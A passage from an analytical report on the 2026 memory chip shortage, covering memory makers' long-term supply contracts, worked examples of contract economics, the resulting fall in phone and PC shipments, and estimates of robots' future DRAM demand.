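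박 reports that SK Hynix plans to keep the share of this volume under long-term contract at a similar level and use the remaining capacity flexibly as the market changes. "Sold out" is therefore a forecast that SK Hynix will find buyers for everything it makes, although some prices are not yet agreed. The forecast is plausible while memory is this short, but customers could still change their plans to buy almost half of that output.

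### Samsung's 60% to 70%

By late October, Samsung had signed contracts with ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more. It had announced the first five in July as its "five major global data center clients". Fortune (2026) suggested that these might be Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft. Phone, car and network companies now want contracts too, according to 권's round-up of the October call.

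Samsung's contracts run for five years, and the two sides extend them by a year each year (권 (2026), *삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지"…5대 빅테크와 5년 계약[컨콜종합]*). If a customer stops extending, its contract still has about four years left, so Samsung would learn of weaker demand well before its contracted sales fell. So far, customers have asked for more additional years than Samsung expected. Some also want more memory in the years their contracts already cover, but Samsung says it has little capacity to spare.

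Reports disagree about how much of Samsung's output is under contract. Nine days before the October call, Shaik (2026) wrote in *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* that five-year contracts already covered 70% of Samsung's conventional DRAM and all of its HBM. On the call, Samsung described contracts for 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity as a target that it was increasingly likely to reach, as quoted directly in 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*. Samsung's own statement is the better evidence, so this report treats the figure as a target.

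The confusion probably began in July. Samsung said then that 60% to 70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity would be under LTAs once it finished talks with five AI customers, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약*. Samsung has since gone from five signed customers to ten, but in October it still called the figure a target. This may be because it will have more capacity in 2030, after P5 and other new lines open, so the same contracts would cover a smaller share of it. TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals as AI demand shows* (2026) had already described the July figure as a share of "future capacity".

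Samsung's current share is unclear. 박's account of its third-quarter filing mentions multi-year memory contracts through overseas subsidiaries but gives no percentage. In late November, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) reported that customers had booked most of Samsung's capacity through 2029. Samsung may have signed more contracts in November, or the report may include volumes under negotiation, as SK Hynix's claim does.

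Samsung also takes prepayments, which it holds as deposits for several years. In July it said it had received about a quarter of these prepayments. Some reports misreported this as 25% of the contracted volume, which would be a far larger sum.

Samsung's accounts give a rough idea of the amount. Its contract liabilities, which are payments for products it has yet to deliver, rose by 8.5 trillion won in the second quarter to 23.6 trillion, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 계약부채 8.5조 급증…글로벌 고객, 메모리 '선점'*. If the whole increase came from memory prepayments, and was the quarter that Samsung had received, the full amount would be about

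8.5 × 4 = 34 trillion won.

That equals about three weeks of Samsung's memory sales at the third-quarter rate, which is little security for five-year contracts. The estimate could be much too high or much too low, because some prepayments may have arrived before April, Samsung's other businesses also take money in advance, and it has signed more customers since. But the timing fits, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*, also connects a 70.4% rise in Samsung's advances during the first half of 2026 with the move to multi-year agreements.

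### Micron's contracts

Micron has disclosed more about its contracts than the two South Korean companies have. It calls them strategic customer agreements, and they are "take-or-pay", which means the customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't take delivery. Most run until the end of 2030, though some customers, such as carmakers, have three-year terms. In August, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the contracts had no exit clause, according to *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026).

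Micron had signed 26 of these agreements by the end of September, up from 16 in June. The number of contracts is a poor guide to volume, because four of the first 16 were with large cloud companies and nine were with smaller suppliers to the car industry, according to Fortune (2026). Share of revenue is a better guide, and Micron expects the agreements to account for more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, as 鲍 reports from the September call. Customers have committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output, so many of those commitments probably come from shorter deals.

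About three-quarters of Micron's expected contract revenue has set pricing terms, usually a floor and a ceiling. Micron and its customers will periodically negotiate prices for the rest, based on the market.

Micron reports about $150 billion of contracted revenue that it has yet to earn, but the agreements would bring in much more at today's prices. Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the quarter to early December 2026. At that rate, its revenue would total about $1,050 billion over the 17 quarters to late 2030. The agreements would provide about $370 billion (35%) of this, including $275 billion under set pricing terms.

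Companies can leave sales that depend on future market prices out of their contracted revenue, so the $150 billion may count the contracts at their price floors. If so, the floors average about 55% of current prices (150 ÷ 275). This is a rough inference, because Micron hasn't published the floors and may expect its revenue to change.

Mehrotra gave another clue by saying that the floors secure a gross margin far above any earlier peak in the industry. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs. Micron's was 87% in the quarter to early September, so a product that sells for $100 costs about $13 to make. At a price of $55, the margin would still be

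1 − 13 ÷ 55 = 76%,

compared with about 61% at Micron's peak in 2018. A floor that sounds very high by past standards could thus allow prices to fall by nearly half.

The table compares the main terms. The coverage figures are not directly comparable, because Micron's is a share of revenue and the other two are shares of capacity.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 14 customers | 10 large customers | 26 agreements |
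| Usual length | Five years | Five years, extended by a year at a time | Until the end of 2030 |
| Coverage | Over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Target of 60% to 70% of capacity in 2030 | Over 35% of revenue through 2030 |
| Price | Follows the market within a range | Floor for conventional memory | Mostly a floor and a ceiling |
| Security | Deposits, amount undisclosed | Prepayments, about a quarter received by July | $32 billion, mostly cash deposits |

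### Would customers keep paying in a downturn?

Suppose a customer has agreed to pay at least $80 for each unit of memory and has paid $20 of that as a deposit. The market price then falls to $40. If the customer honors the contract, each unit costs $80 in total. If it breaks the contract, it loses the $20 deposit and buys the memory elsewhere for $40, a total of $60. The customer saves $20 per unit by doing so, so the deposit is too small to keep it from breaking the contract unless other penalties apply.

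A customer that no longer needs the memory faces the same choice. It could buy the unit as agreed and resell it for $40, losing $40, or break the contract and lose only the $20 deposit.

In general, walking away is cheaper when

market price < price floor − deposit.

| Market price | Cost of honoring the contract | Cost of walking away | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $80 | $90 | Honor it |
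| $60 | $80 | $80 | No difference |
| $40 | $80 | $60 | Walk away |
| $20 | $80 | $40 | Walk away |

The deposit in this example is 25% of the minimum price, close to the figure for Micron, whose customers' $32 billion of financial commitments equals 21% of its $150 billion in contracted revenue. If that revenue is calculated at minimum prices, an average customer relying on this calculation would stay in the agreement until the market price fell 21% below the minimum.

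The level of the price floor therefore matters as much as the deposit. If Micron's floors are about 55% of today's prices, the market would have to fall by about 57%, to 43% of today's level (55 × 0.79), before it became cheaper for a buyer to walk away. The contract price of a standard PC memory chip fell by more than 60% in each of the last two downturns.

A deposit also protects the maker better if the maker waits longer to return it or count it towards purchases. A customer might agree to buy one unit a year for five years and pay a $100 deposit at the start. If the maker deducts $20 from each year's bill, the customer always has $20 at stake for each remaining unit. If the maker keeps the whole $100 until the end, a customer with two years left has $50 at stake for each unit. Walking away then makes sense only if the market price falls below $30. Samsung's description of prepayments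 held for several years suggests something closer to the second arrangement, which would protect it better as the contracts age.

Take-or-pay terms add a much larger penalty. In the example, the customer would still owe the remaining $60 if it refused delivery, so it would gain nothing by buying elsewhere. The penalty works only if the maker can enforce the debt and the customer can pay it.

Solar-panel makers tested such terms after the price of polysilicon, their main raw material, collapsed around 2011. Hemlock Semiconductor, an American supplier, sued a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld over take-or-pay contracts and won a $793 million judgment in 2016. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the following year. The large cloud companies are far richer than SolarWorld was, so memory makers have less reason to doubt their ability to pay, though this may not be true of smaller AI companies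 or car suppliers.

Some customers would probably renegotiate. If the customer in the example walked away, the maker would keep the $20 deposit and could sell the unit elsewhere for $40, for a total of $60. It would therefore be better off settling for any total above $60, which would also avoid suing a company whose orders it may need in later years. The customer would pay more than $60 only to avoid a lawsuit or to keep its supply in the next shortage. They might settle between $60 and $80, depending on how seriously each side took those risks. Whether the customer settled or walked away, the maker would receive more than the market price of $40.

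### Earlier agreements

Memory makers also had long-term agreements in earlier booms. In 2021, Micron said annual volume agreements accounted for more than 75% of its revenue. Its quarterly revenue nevertheless fell 57% in the next downturn, from $8.6 billion in the spring of 2022 to $3.7 billion in early 2023. It had also fallen 43% in three quarters during the downturn of 2018 to 2019, when cloud companies cut orders after building up stocks.

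According to Mehrotra, the old long-term agreements (LTAs) lasted only 12 months and could not force a customer to buy, so customers may have been able to buy less without breaking them. Mehrotra called the agreements misnamed and compared them to a handshake. Prices also remained negotiable as the market moved.

This description comes from Micron, which has since replaced these contracts and has an interest in making the new ones look strong by comparison. But the fall in its revenue supports the main point, that agreements nominally covering three-quarters of its business did little to protect it. These agreements can't show how customers would treat binding contracts, because the old ones weren't binding.

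The makers say the new contracts will make their business steadier because customers have committed money as well as volumes. Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, said the company was moving towards "earnings stability and mid-to-long term demand visibility", according to Evertiq. Samsung told investors in July that it was setting price floors high enough to cover the risk of its future investments.

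Contracts could also help makers avoid overbuilding by letting them match investment to customers' plans, as 박 points out. But they encourage building too. Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, cited the demand visible from long-term contracts as a reason for the company's higher capital spending, according to 鲍. If all three large makers build fabs based on their contracts, they could add more capacity than the market needs, especially if customers have overestimated their own demand.

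Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* forecasts a downturn in the memory market in 2029, after large capacity additions in 2027 and 2028. Most of the new contracts would still have at least a year to run at that point, and SK Hynix says it is sold out through 2029. A fall in prices that year would be the contracts' first serious test.

### Who gains and who loses

The makers gain most when customers honor their contracts. They can't charge more than the price ceiling, but they secure customers for fabs that take years to build. If a customer breaks its contract, the maker keeps the deposit. The makers already have plenty of cash, so the deposits matter more to them as a sign of commitment than as funding for construction.

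Large buyers get a supply of memory they can plan their data centers around, and often a limit on its price. In exchange, they take on much of the risk that AI demand will fall short of expectations. A cloud company that built fewer data centers than planned could pay more than the market price for memory it didn't need.

Small buyers mostly have to compete for the memory left over after contract customers are supplied. If a maker produces 100 units and has promised 60 to contract customers, 40 remain for everyone else. If a problem at a fab then cuts output by 10%, to 90 units, the maker can still deliver the contracted 60 by reducing the remainder to 30, which is a 25% cut for buyers without contracts.

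Small companies have to compete with large ones even for the remainder. Some of it goes into the yearly HBM deals, and large customers are asking for additional volumes. SK Hynix plans to use its uncommitted capacity flexibly, which lets it shift wafers to whichever products and customers bring in the most money. Some smaller companies have secured contracts, including the car suppliers that signed with Micron, but Samsung doesn't have enough capacity to offer a contract to every customer that asks.

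The positions would reverse in a downturn. The makers would have to sell any surplus outside the contracts, so prices there would fall first and probably furthest. In the earlier example, a small buyer would pay $40 while a cloud company that honored its contract paid $80.

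## What the shortage does to phones, PCs and other devices

Phone and PC makers buy memory from the same companies as AI data centers, and the data centers are willing to pay more. Device makers have responded by raising prices, installing less memory and dropping their cheapest models. The market research firm IDC expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

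### How a data center takes memory from a phone

One Nvidia Rubin GPU carries 288 GB of HBM. At a trade ratio of three to one, a memory maker gives up

288 × 3 = 864 GB

of conventional DRAM to produce it, enough for 216 phones with 4 GB each. A rack of 72 GPUs uses up the wafers for about 15,600 such phones.

Many cheap phones use LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory. It is made on older production lines, which memory makers can't switch to HBM without replacing machines. But the largest makers have been phasing out LPDDR4X, so cheap phones are losing supply anyway. Newer phones use LPDDR5, which AI servers now use too.

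Counterpoint found that memory makers still favor higher-margin AI and server memory over phone memory, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). Samsung plans to raise the share of HBM, server DRAM and server SSDs in its sales again in the fourth quarter, 박 reports. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, and use the supply for larger customers in faster-growing markets.

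IDC estimates that multi-year contracts and firm AI orders now take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity.

### Samsung on both sides of the market

Samsung makes both memory and phones, so the shortage helps one part of its business and hurts another. In the third quarter of 2026, its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won, while the business that sells phones and network equipment lost 0.6 trillion. Televisions and appliances lost another 0.2 trillion, which brought the consumer divisions' loss to 0.8 trillion won on sales of 52.1 trillion. It was their second quarterly loss in a row. *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'* (정, 2026) attributes the loss to the cost of memory, raw materials and shipping.

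A year earlier, the phone and network business had earned 3.6 trillion won on sales of 34.1 trillion, a margin of almost 11%, according to TahawulTech's *Samsung Electronics forecasts a strong 2026*. Samsung shipped 61 million phones that quarter at an average price of $304. If it shipped about as many in the latest quarter, the 4.2 trillion won drop in profit works out to roughly $50 per phone, even after any price rises. Memory can't account for the whole drop, because the business also sells tablets and network equipment and paid more for other parts.

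For Samsung as a whole, some of this loss is money moving from one division to another. Suppose the phone business pays the chip division $60 for memory that used to cost $20. Phones earn $40 less, chips earn $40 more, and the group's profit stays the same, although the group misses out on selling those chips to a cloud company. A phone maker with no chip division has nothing to offset the extra $40. Samsung hasn't published its internal prices, but they have probably risen with the market, given the phone business's losses. 고 (2026), in *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*, estimates that memory alone earned about 110 trillion won, more than the whole company's profit.

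On its October call, Samsung forecast "adjustments" in phone and PC demand in 2027 and said component costs would keep weighing on its consumer divisions, according to 黄. According to the same transcript, these divisions will remain profitable in 2027 thanks to higher component costs. That is almost certainly a translation error, since the divisions are losing money, mainly because of those costs. SK Hynix expects PC and phone shipments to fall because memory is expensive and hard to get, but it expects AI demand to make up for the lost demand, 董 reports.

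### Memory's share of a phone's cost

Phone makers' memory costs rose by about 350% in a year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). At that rate, memory that used to cost $20 now costs $90. If memory made up a share *s* of the cost of a phone's parts, and its price is now *m* times as high, the cost of all the parts is

1 − s + (s × m)

times what it was.

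Before the shortage, memory typically made up 10% to 20% of the cost of a phone's parts, and the share was higher in cheaper phones. The table applies IDC's 350% figure to two invented phones, one at each end of that range.

| | Cheap phone | Expensive phone |
|---|---|---|
| Retail price before | $150 | $1,200 |
| Cost of parts before | $100 | $500 |
| Memory before | $20 (20% of parts) | $50 (10% of parts) |
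| Memory now | $90 (53% of parts) | $225 (33% of parts) |
| Cost of parts now | $170 | $675 |
| Price rise needed to cover the extra cost | $70 (47%) | $175 (15%) |

The expensive phone's maker faces a much larger cost increase per phone, but can cover it by raising the price 15%. The cheap phone would have to sell for $220, which someone looking for a $150 phone may not be able to afford.

Real phones will differ from these two because IDC's figure is an average, and a large company with a good contract may pay less. Still, Wang's *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* (2026) reports that Counterpoint had found by the summer that memory cost more than a phone's main processor. TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026) reports that memory has also raised the cost of the parts in Apple's latest phones.

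### Higher prices and less memory

IDC expects every major phone brand to raise its prices by 10% to 30%. That would be enough for the expensive phone in the example, but not for the cheap one. Xiaomi, a Chinese company that sells many low-priced phones, has already raised the prices of several models. Prices of small computers rose early. In December 2025, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of cheap single-board computers, raised the price of its 16 GB model from $120 to $145 and introduced a 1 GB version for $45.

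A maker can also keep the price the same and install less memory. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* gives IDC's example of a phone that had 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage a year ago and might now have 8 GB and 128 GB at the same price. If the expensive phone in the table had the larger configuration, and its memory cost was split evenly between DRAM and storage, the change would cut that cost from $225 to about $131, and the maker would need to recover $81 instead of $175.

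Makers have less memory to cut from cheap phones, because a phone with 4 GB of DRAM already struggles with many current apps. This may be why Counterpoint also found makers dropping their lowest-memory versions and raising the minimum price, according to 凤凰网's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026). In August, 凤凰网's *Counterpoint预测2026年全球智能手机出货量下降14.3%，三星、华为逆势增长* (2026) reported that other makers were expected to save money by using older processors.

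Some phone makers are turning to "reballed" memory, which usually means chips removed from old circuit boards and fitted with new solder balls. TrendForce estimates that these chips will reach 3% to 4% of the smartphone market in 2026 and 7% to 9% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Reballed Memory May Reach 9% of Smartphone Market in 2027* (2026). Most are 4 GB LPDDR4X chips for cheap 4G phones.

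PC makers face the same choices. IDC expects them to reduce the memory and storage in their basic models and says the 2026 holiday season may be the last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price. Some laptops with 16 GB of memory were still on sale for under $500 in early December.

Cars are different because memory is a tiny part of their price. A carmaker can afford to pay several times as much for a memory chip, but it can't deliver a car without one. Carmakers therefore care more about securing supply than about price, which helps explain why so many car suppliers have signed contracts with Micron.

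### Shipment forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In October 2025, Samsung expected the phone market to be roughly flat in 2026, in both units and value. IDC warned that phone shipments could shrink by up to 5%, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*. IDC also thought PC prices might rise by 6% to 8% in a pessimistic scenario. In late 2025, its main forecast was that PC shipments would fall by only 2.4%, as Tarre (2026) reports in *IDC cuts 2026 PC forecast as memory shortages bite*.

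By February, IDC (2026) was forecasting double-digit falls for both phones and PCs in 2026, but still expected the worst to be over by 2027. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) lowered IDC's phone forecast for 2026 further. The December forecast is slightly better for 2026 and much worse for 2027.

| Forecast made | Firm | Phones, 2026 | Phones, 2027 | PCs, 2026 | PCs, 2027 |
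|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | IDC | Down by up to 5% | – | −2.4% | – |
| February 2026 | IDC | −12.9% | +1.9% | −11.3% | Flat |
| August 2026 | IDC | −16.7% | About −3% | – | – |
| August 2026 | Counterpoint | −14.3% | −1.4% | – | – |
| November 2026 | Counterpoint | −13.9% | −6% | – | – |
| December 2026 | IDC | −14.0% | −12.6% | −13.9% | −11.2% |

IDC's December forecast for 2027 was 72 million phones lower than its August forecast, so the August figure works out to about 1,025 million.

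IDC now expects makers to ship 1.09 billion phones in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, which would be the first year below a billion since 2012. It expects them to ship 255 million PCs in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The 2027 figures are about 170 million phones and 36 million PCs below the February forecasts.

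Part of the latest change is timing. TrendForce found that some people bought phones early in 2026 because they feared higher prices, as reported in Semiconductor Today's *Q2 smartphone production down just 8% year-on-year, to 275 million units*. IDC said in October that some brands had also raised their production plans because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027. Between August and December, IDC added about 34 million phones to its forecast for 2026 and cut 72 million from its forecast for 2027. So sales that moved from 2027 to 2026 could account for at most about half of the 2027 cut.

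IDC and Counterpoint agree on smartphone shipments for 2026 but not for 2027. For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, IDC's figures imply 75 in 2027 and 78 in 2028, while Counterpoint's imply 81 and 86, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier by IDC's count and 20% lower by Counterpoint's (Singh, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*). If shipments stayed 22% below their 2025 level throughout 2027, makers would ship about 988 million phones, 9% fewer than in 2026. That total is between the two forecasts, so shipments would have to fall further below their 2025 level to match IDC's and recover a little to match Counterpoint's.

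There are some signs that phone sales will fall further. Phone sales in China fell 22% during November's Singles' Day promotions, and IDC expects the Chinese market to shrink by 16.2% in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi all plan to sell fewer phones in 2027, according to supply-chain sources cited in TechSpot's *Apple, Samsung, and Xiaomi are all planning to sell fewer phones* (2026), though none of them has confirmed it.

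### Fewer phones, more revenue

Phone makers' total revenue is growing even as shipments fall. IDC expects the average phone to sell for $586 in 2026, up 28.7%, and $682 in 2027. Total phone revenue would rise 1.9% in 2027, to $650 billion. Samsung's forecast of a flat 2026 looks wrong for both shipments and revenue, since IDC's figures imply 14% fewer phones but about 11% more revenue.

As with memory, the average phone price is rising partly because individual models cost more and partly because the cheapest phones make up a smaller share of shipments. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that makers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, or 42% of the total. IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, or 19%.

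A rough calculation separates the two effects. IDC's figures put the average price in 2025 at about $455. If phones under $200 sold for $130 on average, all the others must have averaged about $690. At those same prices, the 2027 mix would give an average of

0.19 × $130 + 0.81 × $690 = $584.

The change in mix would therefore explain $129 of the $227 increase between 2025 and 2027, more than half. The true share is probably smaller, because when a phone's price rises from $180 to $220, it leaves the cheap group and this calculation counts that as a change in mix rather than a price rise.

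The same movement across the $200 line makes the drop in cheap phone shipments look worse than it is. Shipments of phones under $200 would fall by 353 million between 2025 and 2027, but the whole market would fall by only 314 million, so shipments above $200 would grow by almost 40 million, or 5%. Many of those extra sales are probably phones that used to cost a little less than $200, or purchases by people who couldn't find anything cheaper. Few are likely to be luxury phones.

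The forecast for PCs is similar. In February, IDC expected PC revenue to rise 1.6% in 2026 while shipments fell 11.3%, which implies an average price rise of about 15%. Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages* puts the 2026 market at $274 billion. IDC now expects PC prices to rise another 15.7% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, the average PC that year will cost about a third more than in 2025.

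### Who loses most

People who buy the cheapest phones have the fewest alternatives. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) wrote that memory prices were unlikely to return to their earlier level, and that this would make phones under $100 "permanently uneconomical". Makers had been selling 171 million of them. Counterpoint expects some buyers to choose a more expensive phone, but more to keep their old phone longer or buy a refurbished one.

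Poorer regions buy more of these phones, so their markets are shrinking faster. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments in 2026 would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa and 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, but only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped early in the year cost more than $800. In December, IDC forecast that shipments in 2027 would fall another 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa, compared with 4.5% in Western Europe, where more people buy premium phones or pay in installments. If both forecasts are right, the Middle East and Africa will receive about 62 phones in 2027 for every 100 in 2025.

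Chinese brands are in the most difficult position among phone makers because they sell so many cheap phones. In August, Counterpoint expected some of them to ship 15% to 34% fewer phones in 2026. IDC says they have to choose between protecting their profit on each phone and their sales. Counterpoint thinks small makers are in the greatest danger and expects some to leave the market. Huawei is the main exception among the Chinese brands. Counterpoint expects its shipments to grow 12% in 2026, helped by its strong position at home and its access to Chinese-made parts.

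The shortage also hurts companies whose own products aren't scarce. Phone makers don't need processors for phones they can't get memory for, and Counterpoint expects shipments of processors for entry-level phones to fall by more than 30% in 2026. Several contract manufacturers have cut capacity after large Android brands reduced their orders.

Apple and Samsung have lost few sales so far. Counterpoint expects each to ship about 1% fewer phones in 2026, and then expects shipments to fall 4% at Apple and 3% at Samsung in 2027. Apple sells mostly expensive phones, many on installment plans, and memory suppliers give it priority. Samsung makes its own memory and has long-standing relationships with mobile carriers. But its secure supply of memory has protected its sales more than its profits, and its phone business is losing money.

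Buyers of the cheapest phones may get some relief before everyone else. TrendForce said on 3 December that LPDDR4X and NAND flash could start to get cheaper in 2027, earlier than it had expected, partly because phone makers are cutting production. Counterpoint expects phone memory to become more expensive overall in early 2027, so any relief may be limited to older types. Even then, GeekRadar points out, a $150 phone will return only if a manufacturer makes one and retailers stock it.

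## Robots as the next source of demand

SK Hynix expects business and personal AI to drive growth in memory demand for the next few years, and robots and self-driving cars to become an important source of demand after that. It did not say how much memory they would use. At currently forecast production levels, humanoid robots would use less than 1% of the world's DRAM in 2030, though cars could use more.

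### What the memory makers predicted

In its October release, SK hynix predicted that business and personal AI would lead the memory market's growth in the short term, and that "physical AI such as autonomous driving and robotics" would lead it in the medium to long term. Physical AI is the industry's name for AI that acts through machines. According to 董's transcript of the call, chief financial officer Woo Hyun Kim said self-driving cars and robots would widen the range of demand. This is a weaker claim, since it would be true even if they used only a little memory, but the difference may come from translation.

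SK Hynix didn't define the medium to long term either. The company based its forecast of a shortage through 2030 on the growth of data centers and the slow expansion of supply, so the forecast doesn't depend on robots.

Samsung forecast record spending on AI infrastructure in 2027, and Xinhua's account of its outlook doesn't mention robots. But Samsung is also preparing for the robot market. Hsiao (2026), in *Micron develops robot memory as Samsung, SK Hynix target physical AI*, reports that all three large memory makers are working on memory for machines that have to process sensor data on battery power.

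Micron gave the most detail. On its September call, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that cars at Level 4 and above usually need more than 200 GB of DRAM and several terabytes of storage, according to 鲍. A Level 4 car can drive itself within a set area or under set conditions without a human ready to take over. Mehrotra said this was about ten times the memory in today's most advanced driver-assistance systems, and he expected humanoid robots to need similar amounts. In June, Micron executives had predicted that mass deployment of humanoids would begin around 2030, according to Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* (2026).

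TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026) reported that Micron expected physical AI to become a bigger source of demand than AI data centers. In 鲍's weaker account, Mehrotra called physical AI only an important source of demand by the end of the decade. The 200 GB figure is a forecast for future humanoids.

### What a robot needs memory for

According to Carr (2026) in *TWIRL #23*, a general-purpose robot runs several AI models at different speeds. The slowest one plans a task, such as making a sandwich. A faster one turns camera images and instructions into movements. Even faster layers would handle fine corrections and reflexes, but Carr says these barely exist yet.

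The planning model can tolerate a delay, so it could run in a data center. The faster models mostly have to run on the robot, because a reply from a data center might take a tenth of a second and the connection can fail. A self-driving car has the same problem, since at 30 meters per second it travels 3 meters in a tenth of a second.

These models need memory for their weights, recent images and intermediate results. As with a chatbot, bandwidth limits their speed, and therefore how often the robot can update its movements. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for robots, has 128 GB of DRAM with a bandwidth of 273 GB per second. If a model has 7 billion weights and each takes up one byte, the computer can run it at most

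273 ÷ 7 = 39 times per second.

A model that filled all 128 GB could run only about twice per second. Robots can partly compensate by computing several movements at once, but the extra capacity is most useful for keeping several models ready.

HBM is expensive and hard to fit into a small machine with limited cooling, so most robots use LPDDR, as phones do. Battery power is also limited. A humanoid with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery that has to last five hours can use only 400 watts on average. A Jetson Thor computer can draw up to 130 watts, almost a third of that.

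Developers also need data-center memory to train a robot's models and test them in simulation. Training the 7-billion-weight model at 16 bytes per weight would take at least 112 GB, which fits on one Rubin GPU. Larger models and thousands of simulated robots need far more, but cloud companies' spending on AI data centers already includes much of this memory, so adding it to the demand from robots would count some of it twice.

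### Memory per robot and per car

The table gives the DRAM in several current and planned systems. The Nvidia figures are from its specifications, and the car figures are from Mehrotra's comparison. The averages for humanoids are Counterpoint's, from 快科技's *马斯克预判：人形机器人DRAM需求 或超过地球上所有应用* (2026). The Tesla figures are from 박's *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (2026).

| System | DRAM |
|---|---|
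| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, for robots | Up to 64 GB |
| Nvidia Jetson Thor, for robots | 128 GB |
| Average humanoid, 2026 | 19 GB |
| Average humanoid, 2030 (forecast) | 39 GB |
| Tesla AI5 chip, planned | 96 GB |
| Tesla AI6 chip, planned for its Optimus humanoid | 144 GB |
| Car with advanced driver assistance | About 20 GB |
| Level 4 self-driving car | Over 200 GB |

Counterpoint's average is far below the memory in the most powerful robot computers, probably because many humanoids on sale today are cheap models for research, teaching or entertainment. Mehrotra's figure of around 200 GB is five times Counterpoint's forecast for 2030. Micron would benefit from the higher figure, but at least one manufacturer, Tesla, plans to use much more memory than the current average.

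### How many robots would matter

Estimates from earlier in 2026 imply that, at the third-quarter rate, the world's DRAM output is roughly 50 exabytes a year (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Samsung's HBM revenue of $8.7 billion in the third quarter was about 12% of its DRAM revenue, which puts its DRAM revenue at roughly $73 billion. Samsung had 37.8% of the market, so all makers together sold about $192 billion of DRAM. At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit, that is about 101 billion gigabits, or 12.6 exabytes, for the quarter.

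A million robots with 128 GB each would need

1,000,000 × 128 GB = 0.128 exabytes,

or about 0.26% of a year's output. They would have to number almost 20 million a year to use 5%.

Humanoid makers are nowhere near that. Market researchers put shipments in 2025 at roughly 15,000. Counterpoint forecasts that DRAM demand from humanoids will grow about twentyfold, from 8,300 to 172,000 units of a thousand gigabits each, between 2026 and 2030. Divided by the average memory per robot, this implies about 55,000 robots in 2026 and 550,000 in 2030. (快科技 gives the totals in terabytes, which are eight times larger than terabits. That would imply about 437,000 humanoids in 2026, so 박's version in terabits is almost certainly right.)

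Other estimates for 2030 range from 250,000 to 1.2 million humanoids a year, according to TechSpot. If DRAM output grows by 20% a year from 2026, it will reach about 104 exabytes in 2030. About 40 million robots with 128 GB each would use 5% of that.

| Example | Machines per year | DRAM each | Total | Share of 2026 output | Share of 2030 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint's 2030 forecast | 0.55 million | 39 GB | 0.02 exabytes | 0.04% | 0.02% |
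| A million robots | 1 million | 128 GB | 0.13 exabytes | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| Highest 2030 estimate, with Micron's figure | 1.2 million | 200 GB | 0.24 exabytes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Ten million Optimus robots | 10 million | 72 GB | 0.72 exabytes | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| A tenth of new cars at Level 4 | 9 million | 200 GB | 1.8 exabytes | 3.6% | 1.7% |

The memory for the 1.5 million Rubin GPUs that KeyBanc forecasts would take up wafers that could otherwise make 1.3 exabytes of conventional DRAM, ten times as much as a million robots would need. This assumes that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of conventional DRAM.

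Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Counterpoint's forecast absurd. He wrote that robots' memory needs "will exceed everything else on Earth", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Robot RAM Needs 'Will Exceed Everything Else on Earth'* (2026). His claim covers only Earth, and he expects almost all computing for superintelligent AI to take place in deep space. Even with that limit, robot makers would have to build about 390 million robots a year, with 128 GB each, to use as much DRAM as the world makes now.

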